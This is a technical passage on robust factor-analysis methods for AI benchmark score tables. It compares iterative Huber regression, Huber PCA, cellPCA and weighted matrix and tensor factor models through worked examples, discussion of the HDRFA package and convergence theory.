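The loading stays below its true value of 1 because the Huber loss limits the influence of the wrong score without removing it. In the first regression, the loading is $1-\tau/3$ for any threshold up to 3. A threshold of 0.1 gives 0.97, and a threshold of 3 or more gives the least-squares answer of zero. In a real table, a very small threshold has a drawback because the fit makes less use of the sizes of ordinary errors.

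The gain could be larger for factor scores than for loadings, because a benchmark table usually has far fewer columns than rows. On Zhu's twelve benchmarks, the first component leaves an error standard deviation of about 0.45, so a threshold of 1.345 standard deviations is about 0.61. If the loadings are known and near 1, Huber regression limits the influence of an error of 10 on one benchmark to 0.61 and spreads it over the other eleven, so the model's factor score shifts by about 0.06, compared with 0.83 under least squares. These shifts are inferred from the formula and ignore the effect of the other errors.

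### Huber PCA

Huber PCA applies the loss to the length of each model's residual vector:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_\tau\!\left(\lVert y_t-Lf_t\rVert\right),\qquad \lVert u\rVert=\sqrt{u_1^2+\dots+u_N^2}.$$

The tangent argument applies here too, with a weight for each row instead of each cell. It leads to these steps:

1. Run PCA and compute the length of each model's residual vector.
2. Set $\tau$ to the median of these lengths.
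3. Give model $t$ the weight $w_t=\min(1,\tau/\lVert y_t-Lf_t\rVert)$.
4. Compute the weighted covariance matrix $S_w=\tfrac1T\sum_t w_t\,y_ty_t^\top$ and take $\sqrt N$ times its $r$ leading eigenvectors as the new loadings.
5. Project each row onto the loadings, $f_t=L^\top y_t/N$, and return to step 3 until the common component settles.

On the 5 × 4 table, the PCA residual vectors have lengths 2, 1, 0, 1 and 3, so $\tau=1$ and the weights are 1/2, 1, 1, 1 and 1/3. The weighted sums of squares and products are

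$$Y^\top WY=\begin{pmatrix}5.33&5.33&5.33&2\\5.33&5.33&5.33&2\\5.33&5.33&5.33&2\\2&2&2&7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, 1, 0.59), so one step of Huber PCA raises the fourth loading from 0 to 0.59, compared with 0.83 for the cellwise regression. Huber PCA gives all four of the affected model's scores a weight of 1/3, although only one is wrong. The cellwise regression gives the wrong score a weight of 0.11 and the correct ones full weight. Huber PCA also halves the weight of the weakest model, whose scores are all correct, because the initial PCA solution fits its fourth score badly.

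Further steps close the gap in the loading. With $\tau$ fixed at 1, the Huber PCA loading converges to 0.83. If each pass resets $\tau$ to the median length, the median shrinks towards zero because the other four rows contain no errors, and the loading approaches 1. In real data, ordinary errors would keep the median well above zero.

However, the affected model's factor score gets worse. PCA happened to give the right factor score because its loading on the benchmark with the wrong score was zero. Huber PCA restores that loading, so the wrong score affects the factor score again. The row weight doesn't prevent this, because it multiplies all of the model's scores equally and cancels in the ordinary least-squares projection that gives the factor score.

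| Fit | Loading on benchmark 4 | Factor score, best model | Factor score, second-best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True values | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PCA | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Iterative Huber regression, τ = 0.5, first pass | 0.83 | 1.86 | 1.04 |
| Huber PCA, τ = 1, first pass | 0.59 | 1.26 | 1.07 |
| Huber PCA, τ = 1, after convergence | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

After convergence, Huber PCA ranks the best model behind the second-best. To rank AI models, an analyst could take the loadings from Huber PCA and then compute each model's factor scores with a separate Huber regression. In this example, that would again give the best model a score of 1.86.

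Scattered errors are also a problem for row weights. If each score independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, 11% of rows would be expected to contain at least one wrong score with 12 benchmarks, 36% with 44 and 74% with 133. With 133 benchmarks, the median residual length would therefore come from a row containing an error.

An error in a single score also lowers the row's weight less when the row has more scores. If ordinary errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, an extra error of size $e$ lengthens a typical residual vector from about $\sigma\sqrt N$ to $\sqrt{N\sigma^2+e^2}$. An error of $5\sigma$ lowers the row's weight to about 0.57 with 12 benchmarks, but only to 0.92 with 133. A cellwise loss with a threshold of $1.345\sigma$ gives that score a weight of 0.27 in either table.

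Huber PCA is better suited to faults that affect a whole row, such as a scaffold that makes all of a model's scores twice as noisy. The model's residual vector is then about twice as long as usual, so all its scores get a weight of about one half. The cellwise loss would downweight only about half of the model's scores, because the errors in the other half would still lie within $1.345\sigma$.

### Starting values and local solutions

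The Huber loss is convex in the residual, but the fitting problem is not jointly convex in the loadings and factor scores, because the model multiplies them. For example, if one model scores 1 on one benchmark, the loss is zero when the loading and factor score are both 1, and also when they are both −1. Halfway between these solutions, both are 0, so the prediction is 0 and the loss is positive, which is impossible for a convex function.

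Shen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Efficient and Statistically Optimal Robust Low-rank Matrix and Tensor Estimation*, note that algorithms can solve such low-rank problems only locally. Each half of the alternation is still easy, because fitting the loadings with the factor scores fixed is a convex problem, and so is fitting the factor scores with the loadings fixed. With a fixed threshold, no step can increase the loss, so the loss converges. It can converge to a local minimum, though, in which case the result depends on the starting values.

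The PCA solution is a convenient starting point, but wrong scores distort it. He et al. recommend starting Huber PCA from a robust two-step estimate, which can improve the result when the data do not follow the elliptical distributions that the two-step method assumes. Benchmark tables are small, so an analyst could also run the fit from several random starts and keep the fit with the lowest loss.

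The existing theory mostly describes the global minimiser, which an algorithm may not find. *Robust Statistical Inference for Large-dimensional Matrix-valued Time Series via Iterative Huber Regression* (2023) extends the cellwise method to data where each observation is a matrix, but leaves open the theory of the iterates. For a related method based on medians, *Quantile factor analysis for large-dimensional time series with statistical guarantee* (2020) analyses the estimates that the alternating algorithm actually computes.

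### The HDRFA package

He and colleagues released both algorithms in the R package *HDRFA*. Version 0.1.5, from July 2024, also contains ordinary PCA and two of the rival methods below (He, Li and colleagues, 2024).

*High-Dimensional Robust Factor Analysis* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the package's `HPCA` function, which, despite its name, runs the cellwise regressions by default (`Method = "E"`). A user who wants Huber PCA in the strict sense must set `Method` to "P". Both methods start from PCA unless the user supplies other values, and they stop after 100 iterations or when the change falls below a tolerance of 0.001.

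By default, the cellwise version does not use one fixed threshold. The source file *R/Myrlm.R* (2024) contains the regression routine, which divides the residuals by a robust estimate of their spread,

$$\hat\sigma=\frac{\operatorname{median}|u|}{0.6745},$$

and applies a threshold of 1.345 to the result. It re-estimates the spread at every pass and stops when the relative squared change in the coefficients falls below $10^{-8}$. With normal errors, $\hat\sigma$ is close to their standard deviation.

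This default adapts to noisy benchmarks, but it has drawbacks in a small table. When the routine estimates a model's factor score from 12 benchmarks, chance alone makes $\hat\sigma$ vary by about a third of its value. The threshold also differs between regressions, so the loading step and the factor-score step do not minimise the same loss, and the argument that the loss never increases does not apply. On the 5 × 4 table the default would fail, because three benchmarks fit exactly and $\hat\sigma$ would be zero. The setting `scale_est="const"` keeps the threshold at a value the user chooses, as in the worked example.

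Neither algorithm estimates a mean for each benchmark, so users have to centre the columns themselves. For AI scores, it would make sense to centre each benchmark on its median and scale it by its median absolute deviation, because a false zero barely changes either one.

### Leverage

The Huber loss caps the residual's part of the pull, but the pull on a loading also depends on the model's factor score. If model $a$ has a wrong score far beyond the threshold and the other residuals stay within it, the loading in a one-factor fit shifts by about

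$$\frac{\tau\,|f_a|}{\sum_{t\ne a}f_t^2}.$$

A model with an extreme factor score can therefore still have a large effect. Statisticians call this leverage. In a one-factor fit, a model's leverage is $f_a^2/\sum_t f_t^2$, which is 0.4 for the affected model in the 5 × 4 table.

If this model had a factor score of 5 instead of 2 and the same error of −5, its scores would be 5, 5, 5 and 0, and its leverage would be 25/31, or 0.81. Given the true factor scores and a threshold of 0.5, the Huber regression would then give the fourth benchmark a loading of 0.08, less than the 0.19 from least squares.

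The correct scores can pull the loading up with a combined strength of at most $0.5\times(2+1+1)=2$. A capped residual for the extreme model would pull it down with a strength of $0.5\times5=2.5$. Because the downward pull is stronger, the loading falls until the wrong score is within the threshold. There the wrong score's pull is $25l$, which balances the upward pull when $25l=2$, or $l=0.08$. A better algorithm would not help, because the wrong loading has a lower total loss on this benchmark (1.5) than the true one (2.4).

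Absolute loss has the same weakness and would give a loading of exactly zero here. *LAD Regression and Nonparametric Methods for Detecting Outliers and Leverage Points* describes absolute-loss regression as robust to outliers with low leverage but susceptible to those with high leverage.

Extreme models are valuable if their scores are correct. *Robust variable screening for regression using factor profiling* (2017) distinguishes good leverage points, which are extreme but lie close to the factor space, from bad ones, which are extreme and lie far from it. A model with four correct scores of 5 would be a good leverage point and would reduce the standard error of a loading by 43% compared with a model whose factor score is 2. Removing every extreme model would discard the observations that are most informative about the loadings.

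In a table with 96 models and one roughly normal factor, a single model can hardly determine a loading by itself, because its factor score would have to exceed the sum of all the others' absolute factor scores, about 76. With the threshold of 0.61, an error in the benchmark score of a model three standard deviations above the mean would shift a loading by about 0.02. With least squares, an error of 10 in the same score would shift it by 0.31. Leverage matters more for factors that depend on a few models. In the data of Maimon and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro has a score of 5.2 on one such factor and could shift a loading on it about nine times as far as a model with a score of 1.

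Benchmarks also have leverage when an analyst estimates factor scores. In *Approximate Quantile Factor Models*, Liu (2026) writes the leverage of benchmark $i$ as $l_i^\top(L^\top L)^{-1}l_i$ and shows that it approaches zero as the number of benchmarks $N$ grows, if every factor affects a fixed share of them. With twelve benchmarks and equal loadings on one factor, each benchmark has a leverage of 1/12.

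But when a narrow skill affects only two benchmarks, each has a leverage of one half. Suppose that, after subtracting the general factor, a model scores 1 on one of them and −4 on the other, and both have a loading of 1 on the skill. With $\tau=0.5$, every factor score between −3.5 and 0.5 has the same Huber loss. No choice of loss can determine which of the two scores is wrong. Estimating a narrow coding or agentic factor robustly would therefore require more than two benchmarks.

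### Rival robust estimators

The closest alternative to iterative Huber regression uses absolute loss. Quantile factor analysis, introduced in *Quantile Factor Models* (Chen, Dolado and Gonzalo, 2019), finds factors for a chosen quantile of the scores instead of their mean. For a residual $u$ and quantile level $q$, the loss is $u\,(q-\mathbf 1\{u\le0\})$, which is half the absolute residual at the median ($q=0.5$). The algorithm alternates between quantile regressions for the loadings and for the factor scores.

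On the 5 × 4 table, one pass from the PCA start recovers all the true loadings and factor scores and leaves a residual of −5 in the corrupted cell. Chen and colleagues show that the method remains valid even when the errors have no finite variance, but it uses the data less efficiently when the errors are ordinary. An absolute-loss regression with three coefficients usually passes exactly through three data points, so a three-factor fit would reproduce three of each model's scores perfectly, whether or not they are correct. Those zero residuals would make wrong scores harder to find.

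Yong He and co-authors published the robust two-step method in 2022. It assumes that the data come from an elliptical distribution, such as the multivariate t, in which each row has its own random scale.

1. Take the difference between the rows of every pair of models, and divide it by its length.
2. Average the products of these scaled differences, $\dfrac{(y_s-y_t)(y_s-y_t)^\top}{\lVert y_s-y_t\rVert^2}$, and use the leading eigenvectors as loadings.
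3. Estimate the factor scores by ordinary least squares.

All pairs of models count equally, so a very noisy row cannot dominate, and the user doesn't have to choose a threshold. On the 5 × 4 table the fourth loading is 0.48, partly because four of the ten pairs include the affected model. With 96 models, only 2% of pairs would include it. The last step has the same weakness as Huber PCA, because one wrong cell still affects the model's factor score in full.

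*T-Rex* (Cederberg, 2025) describes a related estimator that may work better when there are few benchmarks. It combines a robust covariance estimate for elliptical data with factor analysis, which, unlike PCA, gives each benchmark its own error variance.

For single wrong scores, cellPCA is perhaps the most relevant alternative. Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2024), in *Robust Principal Components by Casewise and Cellwise Weighting*, combine one loss for cells with another for rows. Their algorithm computes a robust deviation for each row, in which the cellwise loss already limits the effect of any one score. A single bad cell therefore does not automatically discount the whole row. The fit then multiplies two weights:

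$$w_{it}=w^{\text{cell}}_{it}\times w^{\text{row}}_t.$$

Both losses are bounded. They are quadratic for residuals up to 1.5 robust standard deviations and flat beyond 4, so residuals beyond 4 have zero weight. The Huber weight shrinks as the residual grows but never reaches zero.

This difference helps with leverage. In the example with the extreme model, a scale of 1/3 puts the end of the quadratic zone at 0.5, the same as the Huber threshold. The cellwise loss on the fourth benchmark is then 3.8 for the true loading of 1 and 10.3 for the loading of 0.08, so the bounded loss is lower at the true loading. However, a bounded loss is harder to optimise and has more local minima. If the starting fit is poor, the correct scores may have no influence on the fit. Centofanti and colleagues therefore start from MacroPCA, an earlier method that already resists wrong cells and wrong rows, and estimate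 the scales robustly from its residuals. Each later step lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

Hilder, Hogg and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Heteroskedastic Matrix Factorization*, use a loss that keeps rising, but only logarithmically, as it would if the errors followed a Student t distribution. They developed the method for the spectra of stars. It also takes a known measurement error $\sigma_{it}$ for each cell and minimises

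$$\sum_{t,i}\log\!\left(1+\frac{(y_{it}-l_i^\top f_t)^2}{Q^2\sigma_{it}^2}\right),$$

where $Q$ sets the size at which a residual begins to look suspicious. The corresponding weight is $1/(1+u^2/Q^2)$ for a residual $u$ in units of its measurement error. At five times $Q$ it is 0.04, while a Huber weight at five times the threshold is 0.2. For benchmarks, the measurement errors could come from the number of questions, so a 30-question test would count for less than a 500-question test from the start.

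Hilder and colleagues also discuss how hard it is to tell an outlier from an unusual but real pattern. In their example, 10 of 260 spectra come from a rare type of star. These spectra do not count as outliers if they share a pattern and the model has enough factors to describe it. With fewer factors, they get low weights. The number of factors probably matters as much for AI models. A second factor could represent the apparent agentic strength of the Claude models, while a robust fit with one factor may give low weight to the scores that show it.

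## Iterative projection for scores measured under several conditions

Evaluators often score a model on the same benchmark several times, using different prompts, reasoning efforts or languages, or repeating the run. The results form a stack of tables instead of one score matrix. Each model $t$ has a table $X_t$, with $p_1$ rows for the benchmarks (the $N$ of earlier sections) and $p_2$ columns for the conditions. Iterative projection fits factors to such a stack, and its robust version gives less weight to models whose tables fit badly. Econometricians developed both methods for data such as economic indicators recorded for several countries, so it is an inference that they also suit benchmark scores.

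Each column must represent the same condition for every model and benchmark. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) comes close. It uses three prompting strategies for every model and dataset: the bare question, an instruction to think step by step, and that instruction preceded by worked examples. Only the worked examples differ between datasets. Languages can also serve as conditions. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, tests six open models on mathematics and instruction following in several languages.

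### The matrix factor model

The matrix factor model, which dates from 2019, gives benchmarks and conditions separate loadings:

$$\underbrace{X_t}_{p_1\times p_2} = \underbrace{R}_{p_1\times k_1}\ \underbrace{F_t}_{k_1\times k_2}\ \underbrace{C^\top}_{k_2\times p_2} + \underbrace{E_t}_{p_1\times p_2}, \qquad x_{t,ij} = r_i^\top F_t\, c_j + e_{t,ij}.$$

Row $r_i$ of $R$ holds the loadings of benchmark $i$ on $k_1$ ability factors, and row $c_j$ of $C$ holds the loadings of condition $j$ on $k_2$ condition factors. $F_t$ is a small table of factor scores for model $t$.

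Suppose the abilities are general capability and coding, and the conditions are high and low reasoning effort. The two condition factors could be an overall level, with a loading of 1 at both efforts, and an effort contrast, with loadings of 1 and −1. The left column of $F_t$ then holds the model's two abilities at average effort, and the right column shows how much each ability gains from more effort. Take a coding benchmark with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 and a model with

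$$F_t=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0.2\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_i^\top F_t = (1.0,\ 0.46).$$

The common component of its score is 1.46 at high effort and 0.54 at low effort.

The factor model has no constant term, so an analyst should first subtract the mean or median across AI models from the scores for each combination of benchmark and condition. This removes the effect of a prompt that lowers every AI model's score equally. It also seems better to divide each benchmark's scores by the same number under all conditions, because this only rescales a row of $R$, while a separate divisor for each combination would generally break the product form.

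One could instead treat each combination of benchmark and condition as a separate column of one wide score matrix, but this takes more parameters. *Projected Estimation for Large-dimensional Matrix Factor Models* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of parameters, including the factor scores of one observation, as $(p_1p_2+1)k_1k_2$ for the wide matrix and $p_1k_1+p_2k_2+k_1k_2$ for the matrix factor model. With $p_1=12$ benchmarks, $p_2=5$ conditions and two factors of each kind ($k_1=k_2=2$), the wide matrix needs 244 parameters and the matrix factor model needs 38.

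The saving comes from the strong assumption that, with one factor of each kind, switching from one prompt to another multiplies the common component by the same ratio for every model and benchmark. If a step-by-step prompt helps on mathematics and hurts on factual recall, describing its effect requires more factors.

### The least-squares solution

He, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Matrix Factor Analysis*, fit the model by minimising the squared residuals,

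$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert X_t-RF_tC^\top\rVert_F^2, \qquad \tfrac1{p_1}R^\top R=I_{k_1},\quad \tfrac1{p_2}C^\top C=I_{k_2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The derivation follows the one for PCA, with one more step.

1. Hold $R$ and $C$ fixed. Setting the derivative with respect to $F_t$ to zero gives $F_t=R^\top X_tC/(p_1p_2)$.
2. Put this back into the loss, which becomes
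$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\mathrm{tr}(X_t^\top X_t)-\frac1{p_1p_2}\,\mathrm{tr}(X_t^\top RR^\top X_tCC^\top)\Big].$$
3. Hold $C$ fixed. Only the subtracted term depends on $R$, so the best $R$ maximises $\mathrm{tr}(R^\top M_cR)$, where
$$M_c=\frac1{Tp_2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_tCC^\top X_t^\top.$$
The solution is $\sqrt{p_1}$ times the $k_1$ leading eigenvectors of $M_c$.
4. Hold $R$ fixed. By the same argument, $C$ is $\sqrt{p_2}$ times the $k_2$ leading eigenvectors of
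$$M_r=\frac1{Tp_1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_t^\top RR^\top X_t.$$

Each half is an ordinary PCA, but $M_c$ depends on $C$ and $M_r$ on $R$, so the algorithm has to alternate between the two. It starts from a simpler estimate, α-PCA with α = 0, which treats every column of every table as a separate observation. The starting $R$ comes from the leading eigenvectors of $\sum_tX_tX_t^\top$, and the starting $C$ from those of $\sum_tX_t^\top X_t$.

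Updating $R$ and then using the new $R$ to update $C$ never increases the squared loss. The published algorithm computes both updates from the previous $R$ and $C$, so this guarantee does not strictly apply to it. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, a single pass worked about as well as repeated passes.

### When projection averages errors out

Yu and colleagues had arrived at the same algorithm by a different route. They wanted to reduce the noise before running PCA, and so they multiplied each table by the condition loadings:

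$$Y_t=\tfrac1{p_2}X_tC=RF_t+\tfrac1{p_2}E_tC.$$

This step, the projection, turns $p_2$ columns into $k_2$ columns that still contain the ability factors. The matrix $M_c$ is the covariance matrix of these projected scores, up to a constant, which is why He and colleagues could show that projection and least squares give the same estimates.

Projection reduces the noise because each new error is a weighted average, $\tfrac1{p_2}\sum_j e_{t,ij}c_j$. Suppose there is one condition factor with loadings of 1, and the original errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two conditions. The variance of the projected error is then

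$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{p_2}\right).$$

With 12 conditions and independent errors, the standard deviation falls to $0.29\sigma$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to $0.60\sigma$, and adding more conditions cannot bring it below $0.55\sigma$. Yu and colleagues therefore require the errors to be only weakly dependent across columns.

Benchmark errors probably violate this requirement. A model that saw the test questions during training scores too high under every prompt, and a parser that cannot read the model's answers may fail under every prompt too. Evaluators also tend to ask the same questions under each condition, so the error from the choice of questions, which Wang calls data noise, does not average out. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the prediction noise. An error that is the same under all conditions looks the same as a real skill specific to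 that benchmark, so projection keeps both. Drawing different questions for each condition would reduce data noise, but not the errors from training on test questions or from faulty parsing.

When the errors are independent, projection also reduces the bias in PCA that arises when there are few benchmarks and some are noisier than others. For example, three benchmarks might have true loadings of 1 on a factor with variance 1, and error variances of 0.25, 0.25 and 1. In a large sample of models, the starting estimate gives the noisiest benchmark a loading 29% higher than the other two. Projecting over 12 conditions divides all three error variances by 12, which reduces the excess to 2%.

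### Adding weights

A few models with very large errors can still dominate $M_c$ and $M_r$. He et al. therefore apply the Huber loss to the size of each model's residual table, as Huber PCA does with each row of a single score matrix. The algorithm has six steps.

1. Compute starting values for $R$ and $C$ by α-PCA.
2. For each model, compute $F_t=R^\top X_tC/(p_1p_2)$ and the residual norm
$$d_t=\lVert X_t-RF_tC^\top\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X_t\rVert_F^2-p_1p_2\lVert F_t\rVert_F^2}.$$
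3. Set $\tau$ to the median of these starting norms and keep it there.
4. Give each model the weight $w_t=\min(1,\tau/d_t)$.
5. Compute the weighted matrices
$$M_c^w=\frac1{Tp_2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_tX_tCC^\top X_t^\top,\qquad M_r^w=\frac1{Tp_1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_tX_t^\top RR^\top X_t,$$
and take their leading eigenvectors, scaled as before, as the new $R$ and $C$.
6. Recompute $F_t$, the residual norms and the weights, and return to step 5 until the loadings settle.

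Setting $\tau$ to the median gives about half of the models a weight below 1, even if nothing is wrong with their scores. How far the weight falls depends on how far the model's residual norm exceeds the median. Each norm combines many errors, so if the errors are normal and equally large for all models, the norms differ little and most weights stay close to 1. With 36 cells per table, the standard deviation of the norms is about 12% of their mean, and a model whose norm is one standard deviation above the median gets a weight of 0.89. Barigozzi, He and colleagues likewise note in *Robust Tensor Factor Analysis* (2023) that the weights tend to be equal when the errors are normal. By contrast, a model whose norm is five times the median gets a weight of 0.2. The rule assumes that at least half of the tables are sound.

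The earlier 5 × 4 table shows how both versions handle a single wrong score. Its four columns now represent two benchmarks, each measured under two conditions, and the best model's wrong score of −3 is on benchmark 2 under condition 2. The starting residual norms of the five models are 0.69, 0.34, 0, 0.34 and 4.51. The median is 0.34, so the best model gets a weight of 0.08, the weakest gets 0.5, and the others keep a weight of 1.

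| Fit | Loading of the affected combination, relative to benchmark 1 under condition 1 | Factor score, best model | Factor score, second-best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True values | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PCA on four separate columns | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Least-squares projection | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Weighted projection | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Even without weights, the matrix model recovers half of the lost loading, because the loading of benchmark 2 also depends on its correct scores under condition 1. Adding the weights recovers nearly all of the rest. But the best model's factor score falls below the second-best model's, as it did with Huber PCA, because $F_t$ is still an ordinary projection.

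A single error also has only a weak effect on a weight computed for a whole table. If ordinary errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, an extra error of $5\sigma$ in one cell lowers a model's weight to about 0.77 if the table has 36 cells, compared with 0.57 for a single row of 12 scores. The error also does less damage, because projecting over 12 equally loaded conditions divides it by 12 before it reaches the loadings.

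Outside simulations, the gain from the weights looks modest. He and colleagues applied the method to monthly returns from 1964 to 2019 on 100 stock portfolios, arranged in a 10 × 10 table by company size and by the ratio of book value to market value. They estimated the loadings on 5 to 15 years of data and used them to fit the following year's returns. The weighted version had the lowest error in every setting, but only 0.2% to 1.1% below that of unweighted projection. The weights did more to stabilize the loadings. With two factors and five years of data, the average change in the estimated loading space from one year to the next was 0.16 with the weights and 0.24 without them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

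### Seven models, three benchmarks, twelve prompts

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) share a pool of templates, while the other three each have their own set of 12. Each model's scores fit in a 6 × 12 table, but a common loading for "template 5" would be meaningless because the fifth template for MATH is unrelated to the fifth template for ARC-Challenge.

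The scoring method also matters. Hua and colleagues scored all seven models with an LLM judge, another language model that compares each answer with the correct one. They also scored the four open models by log-likelihood, which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options.

| Layout | Models | Benchmarks | Conditions | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judge | 7 | 3 | 12 templates | 252 |
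| Log-likelihood scoring | 4 | 3 | 12 templates | 144 |
| Both scoring methods | 4 | 3 | 12 templates × 2 methods | 288 |

In the judge layout with one factor of each kind, $R$ holds three benchmark loadings, $C$ holds 12 template loadings, and $F_t$ is a single number for each of the seven models. That makes 22 parameters for 252 scores. Seven models are still far too few for a reliable factor, no matter how many templates are used.

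Projection would change little here. On ARC-Challenge, the judge's scores for a given model have a standard deviation of only 0.5 to 2 points across templates, while the models' averages range from 82.6% to 96.3%. If the other two benchmarks behave similarly, the template loadings should be nearly equal, so projecting onto them would be almost the same as averaging.

Log-likelihood scores vary far more across prompt templates than judge scores do. With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranges from 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, to 90%. The standard deviation is 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models is 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the judge. Hua and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring,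 and their checks by human annotators support this.

The weighted algorithm would have difficulty with errors of this kind. The three benchmarks use the same templates, so a template that fails for Gemma-2 on one benchmark may well fail on the others. Averaging over benchmarks to estimate the template loadings would not remove that error, and the error could appear in the fit as a condition factor. Giving Gemma-2 a low weight would also discount its sound scores. With only four models, the median rule would discount two of them in any case.

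### Averaging over conditions first

The obvious alternative is to average each model's scores over the conditions and fit factors to the resulting score matrix. This is the same as projecting with equal weights, so it is sensible for repeated runs, where every run should count equally.

When conditions differ in how strongly they reflect the factor, averaging loses some precision. With one condition factor and independent errors of equal size, the signal-to-noise ratio (in variances) of the plain average, as a share of the best possible, is

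$$\frac{\left(\sum_jc_j\right)^2}{p_2\sum_jc_j^2}.$$

For three reasoning efforts with loadings of 0.5, 1 and 1.3, this is 0.89. Losing 11% would rarely justify a more complicated model.

More importantly, averaging discards all differences between conditions. In the earlier example with high and low effort, the average is 1.0, and the deviation of 0.46 on either side of it is lost. Two models with the same average could respond very differently to more reasoning time, and no later analysis of the averages could distinguish them. Averaging over languages would likewise hide that a model is strong only in English.

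Averaging also hides errors. Gemma-2's twelve log-likelihood scores on ARC-Challenge range from 25% to 90% with a standard deviation of 28 points, so their mean must lie between roughly 39% and 76%. That is at least about 14 points below its judge-based score of 90.3%, a difference about as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest of the seven models. Scores at the level of guessing are easy to spot in the full table, but averaging combines them with the others into a single plausible number.

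A median over templates would be a simple compromise if most of the templates work. The published summary is not enough to tell whether most of them work for Gemma-2. Three templates at 25% and nine at 90% would give a standard deviation of about 28 points, and so would nine at 25% and three at 90%.

### Cellwise and tensor versions

The cellwise version of the method applies the Huber loss to every score in every table. *Robust Statistical Inference for Large-dimensional Matrix-valued Time Series via Iterative Huber Regression* minimises

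$$\sum_{t,i,j}H_\tau\big(x_{t,ij}-r_i^\top F_t\,c_j\big)$$

by cycling through three sets of Huber regressions.

1. For each benchmark, regress its $Tp_2$ scores on the vectors $F_tc_j$ to get new benchmark loadings.
2. For each condition, regress its $Tp_1$ scores on the vectors $F_t^\top r_i$ to get new condition loadings.
3. For each model, regress its $p_1p_2$ scores on all products of a benchmark loading and a condition loading to get a new $F_t$.

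Rescaling after each round restores the normalisation. In the judge layout, each benchmark loading would be estimated from 84 scores and each model's factor score from 36, compared with seven and three after averaging. The additional scores make it easier to tell a wrong score from a sound one.

The third set of regressions protects the factor scores, something that weighting whole tables cannot do. In the small example, with the true loadings and a threshold of 0.5, the best model's factor score would be 1.83, compared with 0.78 under weighted projection.

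For weighted projection, He and colleagues assume that the errors have a bounded moment of some order slightly above two. The theory for the cellwise version needs only a finite variance, but it also requires the errors to be symmetric around zero. Errors in benchmark scores near 0% or 100% are not symmetric, so this could be the more serious restriction for AI scores. Both theories also assume that, given the factors, all errors are independent across models, benchmarks and conditions, which rules out an error shared by all prompts.

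If evaluators vary several things at once, such as the template and the scoring method, each model's scores form a tensor, an array with more than two dimensions. Barigozzi and colleagues give each of the $K$ dimensions its own loading matrix $A_k$. To estimate one of them, they rearrange each model's array into a matrix $X_{k,t}$, with dimension $k$ in the rows and every combination of the other dimensions in the columns:

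$$X_{k,t}=A_kF_{k,t}B_k^\top+E_{k,t}.$$

Here $F_{k,t}$ and $E_{k,t}$ are the factor scores and errors in the same arrangement, and $B_k$ contains all products of the other dimensions' loadings. The algorithm projects onto $B_k$, computes a weighted covariance matrix, takes its leading eigenvectors as the new $A_k$, and moves on to the next dimension.

The layout with both scoring methods would have three loading matrices, one each for the 3 benchmarks, the 12 templates and the 2 methods. The method loadings could show whether log-likelihood scores reflect the same ability as the judge's scores, although four models are too few to establish this.

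Barigozzi and colleagues also need a bounded moment of order slightly above two, but their guaranteed rate of convergence is slower with fewer than four moments. Their algorithm gives each model one weight for its entire array. With 72 scores per model, an extra error of $5\sigma$ in one score would lower the model's weight only to about 0.86.

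## Convergence guarantees under bounded moments

The estimates from iterative Huber regression provably improve with table size at the same rate as those of PCA, even if the errors have only a finite variance. This guarantee is of limited use for benchmark scores because it applies to the exact minimiser of the loss, which no algorithm is sure to find, and to very large tables with independent errors. Least squares probably reaches the same rate under similar conditions, so the advantage of the Huber loss is a smaller constant. In one standard heavy-tailed case, this nearly halves the variance of the estimates. Applying the theorems to AI scores is again an inference.

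### One score matrix

In their paper on Huber PCA, He and colleagues prove the main result for the cellwise loss. Let $\hat L$ and $\hat F$ be the loadings and factor scores that minimise the total Huber loss at a fixed threshold $\tau$, and let $L_0$ and $F_0$ be the true ones. Then

$$\frac1N\lVert\hat L-L_0\hat S\rVert_F^2=O_p\!\left(\frac{1}{\min(N,T)}\right),\qquad \frac1T\lVert\hat F-F_0\hat S\rVert_F^2=O_p\!\left(\frac{1}{\min(N,T)}\right).$$

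Each left-hand side is a mean squared error, taken over benchmarks for the loadings and over models for the factor scores. The diagonal matrix $\hat S$ has only 1s and −1s on its diagonal and matches the signs of the factors. $O_p$ means that, with high probability, the error stays below some constant times $1/\min(N,T)$, though the theorem does not give the constant.

The smaller dimension matters because the regressions for the loadings and the factor scores each use the other's estimates. A loading is estimated from $T$ scores, so its own sampling variance is of order $1/T$, and a factor score is estimated from $N$ scores, so its own variance is of order $1/N$. The bound for both is the larger of the two orders, so with 12 benchmarks, increasing the number of models from 96 to 960 does not improve it.

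The theorem requires strong factors with distinct variances. The loadings and factor scores must be bounded, so that no model can be extreme enough to determine a loading by itself. Given the factors, the errors must be independent across models and benchmarks. Each error must have a finite variance and a continuous density that is symmetric around zero and positive everywhere.

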